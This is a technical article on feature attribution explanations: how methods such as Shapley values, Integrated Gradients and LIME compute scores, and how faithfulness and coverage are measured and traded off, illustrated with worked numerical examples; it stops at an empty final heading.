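# Faithfulness and coverage in feature attribution explanations

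## What a feature attribution is and how it is computed

A feature attribution explains a machine learning model's output by giving each feature a numerical score for how much it contributed. The features can be the entries on a loan form, the words of a film review or the patches of a photograph. Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to care about such explanations, because they must send anyone they turn down a notice with the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one US bank's proposal to choose those reasons by their attribution scores.

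*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, describes a typical credit refusal. A model estimates the risk that an applicant will be bad credit. Its average estimate is 0.3, but its estimate for this applicant is 0.68, and the application is refused. The explanation is a chart that gives each of the applicant's features a signed score, red for positive and blue for negative. Together, the scores raise the estimate from 0.3 to 0.68.

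If the chart showed +0.15 for loan length and −0.05 for a steady job, most readers would conclude that the long loan counted against the applicant, that the job helped, and that the loan's length mattered about three times as much as the job. They would also expect all the scores to add up to the 0.38 that needs explaining. Many would also expect a shorter loan to lower the risk. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a requirement for this kind of reader that the output should change if an applicant acts on a listed feature.

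Scores don't always support that last step, and readers tend not to notice. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that decides on credit card limits. The participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When a question went beyond that, they often answered from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked. One mistake the paper describes is concluding from a negative score that the feature's value should be increased. The conclusions a score supports depend on the formula used to compute it, and several formulas are in common use.

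### Models, features and baselines

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x with d features, x₁ to x_d, and returns a single number f(x), such as a risk or a price. If the model chooses among several classes, f(x) is its output for one of them. A feature is any unit that receives a score, often a single entry of x, though an explanation of an image model may group pixels into patches and score those. The score of feature i, written φᵢ, is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

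A feature's push up or down is measured from a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the feature's absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the need for a baseline to how people ordinarily assign blame, by imagining the case without the cause. A credit model has no built-in way to run without an income, so somebody has to choose a stand-in. Common choices are a row of zeros, a black image or the average applicant. Another option is to average the results over a set of reference inputs.

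The choice of baseline determines what the scores explain. The chart above starts from the average estimate, so its scores explain why this applicant looks riskier than applicants in general. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) instead compares each declined applicant with 50 applicants who passed (30 in one dataset), drawn from a band near the cut-off, so its scores explain what separates the applicant from people who only just got the loan. If an applicant's income is below average but the same as that of the people who narrowly passed, income will usually get a score against the average baseline and none against the narrow passers.

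Here, a feature attribution explains one prediction. It is easily confused with an explanation of a whole model, because both are shown as bar charts with one bar per feature. The best-known whole-model explanation is permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and records how much worse the model's predictions get. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) leaves permutation importance out of its study of attributions, partly because the results don't belong to any particular input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature can matter a great deal to a model overall and hardly at all to a particular prediction, or the reverse.

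### The main methods

The simplest scores come from the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ that give how fast the output changes as each feature moves slightly. Slopes alone don't measure contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a formula for a person's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show where to put the next dollar. But if the person put $100,000 into x₁ and only $1,000 into x₂, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from x₁ and $10,000 from x₂, and the order of the two flips. Gradient times input makes the same multiplication for any model that has slopes:

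φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This takes one backward pass through the network and implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Its weakness is that a slope describes the model only very close to x. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though x is the only feature and raised the output from 0 to 1.

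Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, skips the slopes and runs the model again with one feature set to its baseline value:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Each score then gives the exact effect of removing that feature alone. This requires an extra run of the model for every feature. Removing features in groups gives different scores. When Ancona and colleagues slid a grey square over a photograph, the scores concentrated on the main subject only when the square was large.

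Shapley values deal with groups directly. They come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S keep their real values and all others take the baseline. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its change averaged over all possible orders, or, grouping the orders by which features came earlier,

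φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The changes along any single order add up to f(x) − f(x′), so their averages do too. Papers call this sum rule completeness or efficiency. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff satisfies the sum rule and three further conditions: interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets zero, and when two games are combined, each player's shares combine in the same way.

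*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the version of this method used for the loan chart. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output given only the features in S. When S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction, which is the 0.3 in the chart. An exact calculation needs a value for all 2^d sets, so in practice software samples them or uses a shortcut that exists for models built from decision trees. The expectation is also hard to estimate. A common substitute fills in the missing features from other rows of the data, as if features were independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) stresses that the two approaches give different scores when features are correlated, as they usually are. The uniqueness proof therefore guarantees a single set of scores only after someone has chosen how to handle missing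 features.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs the flat-slope problem by looking at the whole way from the baseline to the input. It moves all features together along a straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope along the line, and multiplies by the distance the feature travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

For the function that goes flat after 1, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. The sum rule follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, which takes far fewer model runs than a Shapley calculation for thousands of pixels.

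Integrated Gradients, like Shapley values, was originally claimed to be the only method of its class that meets certain conditions. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied four replacements, each with its own set of conditions. Both methods obey the sum rule but can still give different scores. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and baseline 0, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, wrote that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

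LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box and fits a simpler model to it. It makes many altered copies of the input in which some features are missing (words deleted, image patches greyed out), runs the model on each, and then fits a linear formula g to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. In symbols, LIME chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

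over the copies z, where the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from x, and where g may use at most K features. The coefficients of g are the scores. In the paper's own illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. LIME's scores need not obey the sum rule. Lundberg and Lee showed, however, that one particular weighting with no limit on the number of features turns the same regression into a way of computing Shapley values.

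*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a neural network's output back layer by layer. The method divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays the same.

### A worked example

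A very small model is enough to show how these methods differ. Let f = 2a + bc, with a = b = c = 1 and a baseline of 0 for all three. The output is 3, and the baseline output is 0.

Feature a adds 2 to the output regardless of b and c, and every method gives it an attribution of 2. The term bc is an interaction, an effect on the output that depends on several features jointly and belongs to none of them alone. It adds 1 when b and c are both present and 0 otherwise.

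Leave-one-out gives b a score of 1 because removing b lowers the output from 3 to 2. Removing c instead lowers the output by the same amount, so c also scores 1. Gradient times input gives the same scores, since the slope in b is c, the slope in c is b, and both equal 1. For the Shapley value, adding b raises the output by 1 if c has already been added, and by 0 otherwise. Half of the six possible orders put c before b, so b gets 0.5, and so does c. In Integrated Gradients, the slope in b rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the straight-line path, with an average of 0.5.

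| Method | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The scores differ because the methods divide the interaction between b and c differently, not because any of them has made an arithmetic error. Leave-one-out and gradient times input credit the full interaction to both b and c, so their scores add up to 4 when the output is only 3. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients split it equally. LIME can give either result, depending on its weights. If all eight combinations of present and missing features count equally, its linear fit gives b and c 0.5 each. As the weights increasingly favour copies with a single feature missing, the scores approach 1 each. The scores also depend on the baseline. If b is 1 in the baseline and the other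 two features are still 0, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give b a score of 0 and c a score of 1.

Removing b alone lowers the output by 1, removing c alone lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. No formula that gives each feature a single score can match all three effects by adding the scores. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that the scores from gradient times input, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and two layer-by-layer methods match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

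The applicant who hoped to learn what to change has the same problem. A score of 0.5 for b poorly predicts the effect of setting b to zero, which lowers the output by 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a broader result about methods that obey the sum rule and treat features without interactions separately, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. With these methods, one cannot conclude that a user does better than random guessing at predicting how the model would respond to a changed input. The result holds even for mildly rich classes of models, and avoiding it requires strong extra assumptions about the data or the training.

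### Features inside a model

The features in these formulas can also be neurons inside the network. A neural network computes its output through layers of neurons, and each neuron's numerical value on a given input, its activation, can serve as xᵢ. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score neurons by how much they contribute to a language model's preference for "are" over "is" after the words "The parents", with the neurons' activations on "The parent" as the baseline. They use Integrated Gradients and also a method that needs less compute, which multiplies the change in activation by a modified gradient. The second method halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. This rule comes from layer-wise relevance propagation and keeps the sum rule true. For the term bc, it would give b and c 0.5 each.

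Many researchers doubt that single neurons are the right units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that offers different units. Its encoder takes a vector h of the model's activations and computes a much longer vector,

u = g(W(h − b₁) + b₂)

where W, b₁ and b₂ are learned numbers and g is a function such as one that turns negative values into zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds h from u. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild h accurately while keeping nearly all of u at zero, so that on any given input only a few entries are active. Each entry of u is an SAE feature, with an activation of its own and therefore a possible score. The rebuilt h is never quite the original, and the leftover error can affect the model's output as well. Arora and colleagues accordingly let the error receive a score next to the features.

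## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model actually computes. Shanklin and colleagues point out that, similarly, under the official interpretation of US lending rules, a lender's stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." Otherwise, a lender could reject someone because of a protected characteristic and put a harmless reason in the notice.

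The correct attribution scores for a large model are unknown, so researchers test an explanation by changing the input, seeing how the output changes, and checking whether the scores fit. The result depends heavily on which changes they make and what they count as a fit.

### Plausibility, truth and stability

People tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, which is different from whether it is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues made famous the example of a model that tells huskies from wolves only by the snow in the background. A faithful heat map for this model would highlight the snow, which would look like a mistake, while most people would be convinced by an unfaithful map that highlighted the animal's face.

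One way to detect explanations that only look right is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, or train a new model on shuffled labels, and then explain the same image again. The explanation should change because the computation has changed. Subhash and colleagues report that in the shuffled-label test, Integrated Gradients and two other gradient-based methods still produced pictures that could mislead an unsuspecting user. One suspected reason is that multiplying a gradient by the input leaves the input's outlines visible in the picture, whatever the model has learned.

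An explanation can also be right about the world but wrong about the model. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers a series in which each value depends on the one before it, so the first value affects the future through the second. But the paper's simplest forecasting model uses only the second value, so a faithful explanation gives the first a score of zero. KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, gives it 0.00. ShapTime, a variant made for time series, gives it 1.27, which the paper attributes to the link between the two values in the data. The opposite case, in which a model has learned something false and a faithful explanation shows it, matters more to people who debug models.

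Stability is about whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure it by taking all the inputs z that lie within a set distance of x and have the same model output, and finding the largest change in the scores:

max over z of D(φ(x), φ(z))

Here D is a distance between two lists of scores. A lower value means a more stable explanation. A chart that gave every applicant the same scores would be perfectly stable but worthless, and a faithful explanation can be unstable. For example, let f = max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to x₁ at the input (1.01, 1) and to x₂ at (1, 1.01). The two inputs are almost the same and the output is 1.01 both times, but it comes from x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second, so scores that describe this switch have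 to change abruptly.

Stability and faithfulness sometimes improve together. Raw gradients are often noisier than the model they come from, and Subhash and colleagues cite work in which averaging explanations over nearby inputs made them more stable and more faithful.

### The main measurements

As in the Shapley formula, v(S) is the model's output with only the features in S at their real values. Let N be the set of all features, and let R be a short list of features that an explanation picks out, usually the few with the highest scores. Two common measurements test the list:

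comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without R)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when the features listed in the explanation are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, so a low value is good. Both were first designed for text, where removing a feature means deleting a word.

Deletion and insertion curves extend the same idea to lists of every length. Deletion removes features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and tracks the output as it falls. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. If Tₖ is the set of the k highest-scoring features, the areas under the two curves amount to

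deletion = average over k of v(N without Tₖ)

insertion = average over k of v(Tₖ)

A good ranking makes the output fall quickly under deletion and recover quickly under insertion, so deletion should be low and insertion high.

These four measurements use only the order of the scores. To test the numbers themselves, Bhatt and colleagues pick many random sets S of a fixed size and correlate the total score of each set with the effect of removing it:

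corr over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S,  v(N) − v(N without S) )

A correlation ignores scale, so scores that are all ten times too large can still get a perfect 1. Infidelity penalises errors of scale as well:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

I is a list of changes to the features, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. The first term is the change in output that the scores predict, and the second is the actual change. Here φᵢ is an effect per unit of change, which makes no difference for features that are either on or off. These measurements are still in regular use. For instance, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to explanations of six language models on seven prompts.

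Shanklin and colleagues give a small example in which the measurements contradict each other. A model has four on/off features and outputs 20 when all of them are on. Switching off feature 1 alone lowers the output to 8, while switching off feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it to 17, 18 or 19, respectively. When only two features are on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. With fewer than two on, the output is 0.

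Explanation A scores the four features 12, 3, 2 and 1, which are the exact effects of switching each one off. Explanation B scores them 2, 4, 3 and 1, and explanation C scores them 2, 1, 4 and 3. Each explanation's list R contains its two highest-scoring features. For A, these are features 1 and 2. Removing them leaves an output of 6, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 6 = 14. Keeping only them gives an output of 1, so sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19. The table also gives the correlation and the two curves, calculated from the same outputs. Infidelity and the correlation use outputs with one feature removed at a time.

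| Explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Correlation (high) | Deletion (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Sufficiency (low) | Insertion (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 14 | 19 | 8.0 |
| B | 25.5 | −0.10 | 8.4 | 15 | 13 | 9.2 |
| C | 28 | −0.36 | 7.8 | 19 | 14 | 8.6 |

Infidelity, correlation and deletion all favour A, comprehensiveness favours C, and sufficiency and insertion favour B. Better data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since the model is fully known and there is no sampling noise. The metrics disagree because they cover different situations, and feature 1 matters a great deal when the other three features are on but very little when only feature 2 is on.

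### Size and direction

A score can have the right size and the wrong sign. The Faithfulness Violation Test, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, introduced, checks the sign. It takes the feature with the largest score in absolute value, call it feature m, and removes it:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without feature m)

Removing a feature should lower the model's confidence in its prediction if the feature's attribution φₘ is positive, and raise it if φₘ is negative. The explanation fails when φₘ · ΔC is below zero, where ΔC is the drop in confidence from removing the feature.

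Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine explanation methods and nine datasets. They focused on attention, a set of weights inside a network that determine how much each word or image region feeds into the next step. These weights are never below zero, though many people read them as importance scores. In one of the paper's examples, the model classifies a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative. Raw attention can only mark both phrases as support for that classification.

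Raw attention failed the test on 31% of predictions for Yelp reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient cut the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. The paper stresses the signs that the gradient supplies, but they seem to be only part of the reason. Using just the absolute size of the gradient left all the scores positive, yet failures still dropped to 15%, 7% and 25%, so much of the improvement must come from ranking a different feature first.

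The usual measurements barely detected these sign errors. On two models that answer questions about images, raw attention had the wrong sign about 40% of the time, but its sufficiency was comparable to that of attention times gradient, or better. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging over a large share of the words hides a mistake about the top word, because the words below it mostly have the right sign. Their comparison didn't include infidelity, which uses signed changes and so would at least penalise a wrong sign.

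No method passed everywhere, and Integrated Gradients failed on 4% of predictions for one model and 23% for another. The test is fairly lenient because it makes one large change to one feature per prediction. A stricter version raises and lowers every feature slightly. The gap between size and direction also appears inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP scores for SAE features correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of each feature's effect but did not correlate significantly with its direction.

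### Faithful with respect to what

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines an attribution as faithful to a model only with respect to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance ξ. An intervention is a deliberate change, such as blanking out a word or turning down an internal feature. The definition has two conditions.

The condition they call agreement is that the scores predict what each intervention in the family will do. If Δ̂ is the change in output worked out from the scores alone and Δ is the change that actually happens, then

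|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

The other condition, validity, requires that the model was trained on the kind of input the interventions produce. According to the paper, gradients violate agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know what happens if a word is removed. SHAP and occlusion violate validity because the values they fill in are often unlike anything in the training data.

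In the earlier example, f = 2a + bc, the choice of family and tolerance determines which scores meet the agreement condition. The leave-one-out scores of 2, 1 and 1 exactly match the effect of removing any single feature, while the Shapley values of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 are off by 0.5 for b and for c. If the family is "remove one feature" and the tolerance is 0.1, leave-one-out meets the condition and Shapley values don't. If the family is "remove any set of features" and the tolerance is 0.5, the result is reversed. Removing b and c together lowers the output by 1, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 2, so leave-one-out fails. Shapley values are never off by more than 0.5 for any set, so they pass.

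For this reason, it is not enough to say that an explanation is faithful. Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness "incompletely specified" and argue that better instruments would not bring the rival measurements together, because each one measures a different quantity exactly. Someone still has to decide what a reader is supposed to conclude from the explanation, which changes to the input bear on that conclusion, and how to combine the results. They think only the explanation's purpose can settle these questions.

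In their lending example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so both get zero.

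The validity condition is more debatable than the agreement condition. It rules out an explanation just because the inputs are strange, even if the explanation correctly predicts how the model will respond to them. Someone testing a model against attackers might want such an explanation. For most other users, the condition answers the oldest objection to measuring faithfulness by removing features, which is that removal creates strange inputs.

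### Inputs the model never saw

Removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in it or a sentence with every third word missing. If the output drops, it may be because the model lost information it was using, or only because the input was unfamiliar. This problem affects any measurement above that relies on such removals, as well as attribution methods that remove features to compute their scores.

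Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show in *Back to the Baseline* that the problem occurs in practice. They scored over 15 attribution methods by deletion on more than 2,000 images and varied only what replaced the deleted pixels, using replacements such as zeros, average values, random noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement.

They also prove that this happens even in linear models. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the output changes by the feature's weight times its value, so gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are the best possible methods. If removing it means adding random noise, the change depends on the feature's weight but not its value, so the plain gradient is best. In the earlier example of two investments, using zeros would rank the larger investment first, while adding noise would rank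 the smaller one first.

Insertion ranked methods fairly consistently across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, so at first it looked better than deletion. But insertion begins with an image that is all replacement, and Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images similar to that data. They conclude that insertion favours whichever method makes the image recognisable fastest. The starting image is also not neutral, since for most of the replacements the model confidently assigned a class to an image containing nothing else.

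The time-series paper takes the objection further. It compares two models,

f₁ = βx₂ and f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

on data where x₂ always equals δx₁. The bracket is then always zero, so the models give identical forecasts on every real input. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients both give x₁ a score of 0.00 under f₁ and 0.20 under f₃. The paper counts the 0.20 as an error, because it comes entirely from inputs that never occur. One could just as well say that f₃ does compute with x₁, and that anyone who altered x₁ alone would see the forecast move. The choice of intervention family decides between the two answers.

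Researchers have answered the objection in three main ways, each with drawbacks. One is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. It removes the top-scoring features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model has trained on such inputs, their unfamiliarity no longer explains the drop. But ROAR requires new training runs for every explanation method tested, and it tests a different model from the one being explained. If two features carry the same information and the original model used only one, the new model can use the other. Accuracy then stays high, and a correct explanation of the original model looks wrong.

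Another reply is to fill the gap with something realistic, for example by having an image generator repaint the removed region. Picard and colleagues use the husky example to show how this can fail. If the evaluator removes the snow, the generator paints it back in because snow fits the scene, and if the evaluator removes the dog, the generator adds more snow, so the decisive feature stays in the image either way. Among the existing replacements they tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose constructing an image that leaves the inputs to the network's last layer at zero. This gives a better trade-off, but each model needs its own image, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

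The remaining option is to train the model on inputs with gaps. Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, did this with a language model called Steerling-8B. During training, they hid each word with a probability that varied from 0 to 1 and had the model fill in the gaps, so it learned from texts with anything from no words to all words missing. A text with a hidden word is therefore a normal input for the model. Whoever wants the explanation has to control the training, though Madsen and colleagues say the approach also works when fine-tuning an existing model, with weaker guarantees. Steerling-8B comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. Training on gaps also ensures only validity. The model's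 word scores are leave-one-out scores, which can still mispredict the effect of removing two interacting words together.

### Whether the measurements rank methods consistently

Faithfulness measurements mostly disagree on which methods are best, so the differences between them matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey summarise a study by Tomsett and colleagues that found only weak correlations between popular faithfulness measurements. A method that came first on one often came last on another. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measurements and reporting where they disagree.

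Attempts to make these measurements more reliable have partly succeeded. Blücher and colleagues found that the deletion and insertion rankings of six methods changed depending on what replaced the removed features, and proposed a new measurement, SRG, to make the rankings more stable. When Picard and colleagues tested SRG with more methods and a wider range of replacements, some of the instability remained.

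*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) presents an attribution method for language models that does better on the paper's own measurements, which use the whole distribution of scores, but slightly worse on insertion. According to the paper, this is because the method spreads its scores over many words, so a little noise can change their order, which insertion depends on. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that researchers introducing a new method can improve its standing by choosing the measurement.

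*XAI-Units* (2025) traces the difficulty to the lack of correct scores to compare against, so measurements such as infidelity give only a rough indication of how methods compare. *TextFocus* (2024) tries to supply a correct answer by joining sentences from different classes into one text, such as a positive and a negative review, and checking whether the scores for a class fall on the sentences that belong to it. Among six methods on three classification tasks, Integrated Gradients did best overall, taking into account how much computation each needed. This test works only if the classifier uses the sentences it should. If a model had learned a shortcut, like the snow behind the huskies, a faithful explanation could be rated poorly.

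## What it means for an explanation to cover more, and what that costs

An explanation can be faithful and still leave out most of what a model does. If the loan chart had a single bar, for loan length, the bar might be accurate, but the applicant would learn little about the refusal. Coverage is how much of what a model does an explanation describes. Researchers measure it in several ways, and an explanation can gain coverage by one measure while losing it by another.

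### Four senses of coverage

The most obvious measure of coverage is the number of features with a non-zero score, which LIME caps with its limit K. Another is the share of the output that the scores account for, which is their total divided by f(x) − f(x′). Under the sum rule, this share is always 100%, however many features have non-zero scores.

Coverage can also mean the number of pairs of features that an explanation puts in order. With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so a full ranking of 20 features orders 190 pairs. An ordered list of only the top three orders 54, with 3 among those features and 51 between them and the other 17. Finally, coverage can mean the range of inputs an explanation applies to. A bar chart for one applicant covers only that applicant. A sufficient subset is a set of features whose values fix the prediction whatever the other features are, so it covers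 every applicant who shares those values.

An explanation can cover more in one of these senses while covering less in others. For example, in the model f = 2a + bc, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 2 for a and 0.5 each for b and c. Deleting the scores for b and c leaves an explanation that covers one feature instead of three and two-thirds of the output instead of all of it. But the shorter explanation applies to more inputs, because a adds 2 whatever b and c are, whereas the Shapley value of b is bc/2, which would be 1.5 if c were 3.

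Papers use the word "completeness" for three different things. Sarpong and Commey use it for the sum rule. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses it in its title for a ranking that orders every pair of features, and proves that such a ranking cannot also be faithful and stable when features are strongly correlated. In research on the insides of language models, a circuit is complete if it contains every internal unit that contributes to the behaviour. The Shapley values of f are complete in the first sense but not the second, because b and c tie. Subhash and colleagues found that other terms are used inconsistently too. For example, some papers call a property robustness while others call it stability or even fidelity.

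### The argument for a trade-off

The argument that greater coverage reduces faithfulness has three premises. First, every score is a claim about the model, so a longer list of scores can be wrong in more ways. Second, claims about weak or interacting features are the most likely to be wrong. Third, the sum rule adds errors because it requires attributing the joint effects of several features to single features. If these premises are right, a shorter explanation that leaves part of the output unexplained should be more faithful.

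The premise about claims is partly a matter of logic, because adding a claim to a list can never raise the probability that everything on the list is true. If each score had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a list of 20 scores would be entirely right only 36% of the time. In the small model, the Shapley value of a matches the effect of removing a, but the values of b and c are each 0.5 lower than the effect of removing that feature, so deleting those two scores leaves a list with no errors.

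Deleting the score for b works only if readers take a missing score to mean "no comment". Many will take it to mean "no effect", which implies a score of 0 for b and raises the error from 0.5 to 1. A shorter explanation is therefore safer only when it is clear what a missing score means.

A weak feature can still be scored correctly. If the small model had a fourth feature that just added 0.1 to the output, every method in the earlier table would give it a score of exactly 0.1. Weak features become a problem when the scores are estimates. If sampling can shift each score by 0.2, feature a's score of 2 will stay positive, but the fourth feature's score of 0.1 could become negative.

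Interactions between features cause errors even when the scores are calculated exactly, and these errors can affect the strongest features. In the model 0.1a + 10bc, b and c get Shapley values of 5 each, although removing either one lowers the output by 10. Only the score for a, the smallest, matches the effect of removing its feature, so dropping the lowest score to make the explanation more faithful would remove the only accurate one. Explanations of real models can also be wrong about the top-ranked features, as Liu and colleagues found with attention weights.

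The premise about the sum rule is partly true in the small model. The term bc contributes 1 to the output, so the sum rule requires the scores of b and c to add up to 1. Removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1, so scores that matched both effects would add up to 2. Any split of the credit therefore produces errors on these two removals that total at least 1. Dropping the sum rule allows the leave-one-out scores of 1 and 1, which match both removals but overstate the effect of removing b and c together. The sum rule thus affects which removals the scores get wrong, but some error remains either way because the method scores only individual features and not their interaction.

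*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although the model is responding to the double negative they form. Removing "never" makes the classification negative. A reader who looked only at the positive score for "fails" could easily conclude that the model treats the word as praise.

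### What omission costs

Leaving a feature out of an explanation can mislead as much as scoring it wrongly. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* requires the model to justify the presence of every feature included in an explanation, which an empty explanation satisfies. The paper contrasts this with a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues adopted for Integrated Gradients: if an input and a baseline differ in just one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Giving every feature any non-zero score satisfies that requirement.

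Which kind of error matters more depends on the reader. According to Subhash and colleagues, a patient who wants to reduce a cardiac risk needs a short list with no false entries. A scientist who studies a model of protein interactions, by contrast, can use expert knowledge to remove false entries but cannot recover a real effect that the explanation omits. The scientist may also be willing to spend a long time reading.

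Adding the right things can also make an explanation more faithful. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared explanations that score single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. They used two language models, BERT and BART, to decide whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another and to check claims against evidence. A phrase pair contains more words than a single-word entry, so they adjusted the lists until each type of explanation selected the same number of distinct words.

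Single-word scores did better on comprehensiveness and phrase pairs did better on sufficiency, both measured here by how often the model's prediction changes. The advantage of phrase pairs on sufficiency makes sense if the model needs a phrase from each sentence to reach its answer, because a method that scores words one by one may pick several from one sentence and miss their counterparts in the other. Phrase pairs were also the most useful to a second model that Sun and colleagues trained to predict the first model's answers. The number of words was the same throughout, so the gain came from information about which words work together.

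### What the impossibility theorem proves

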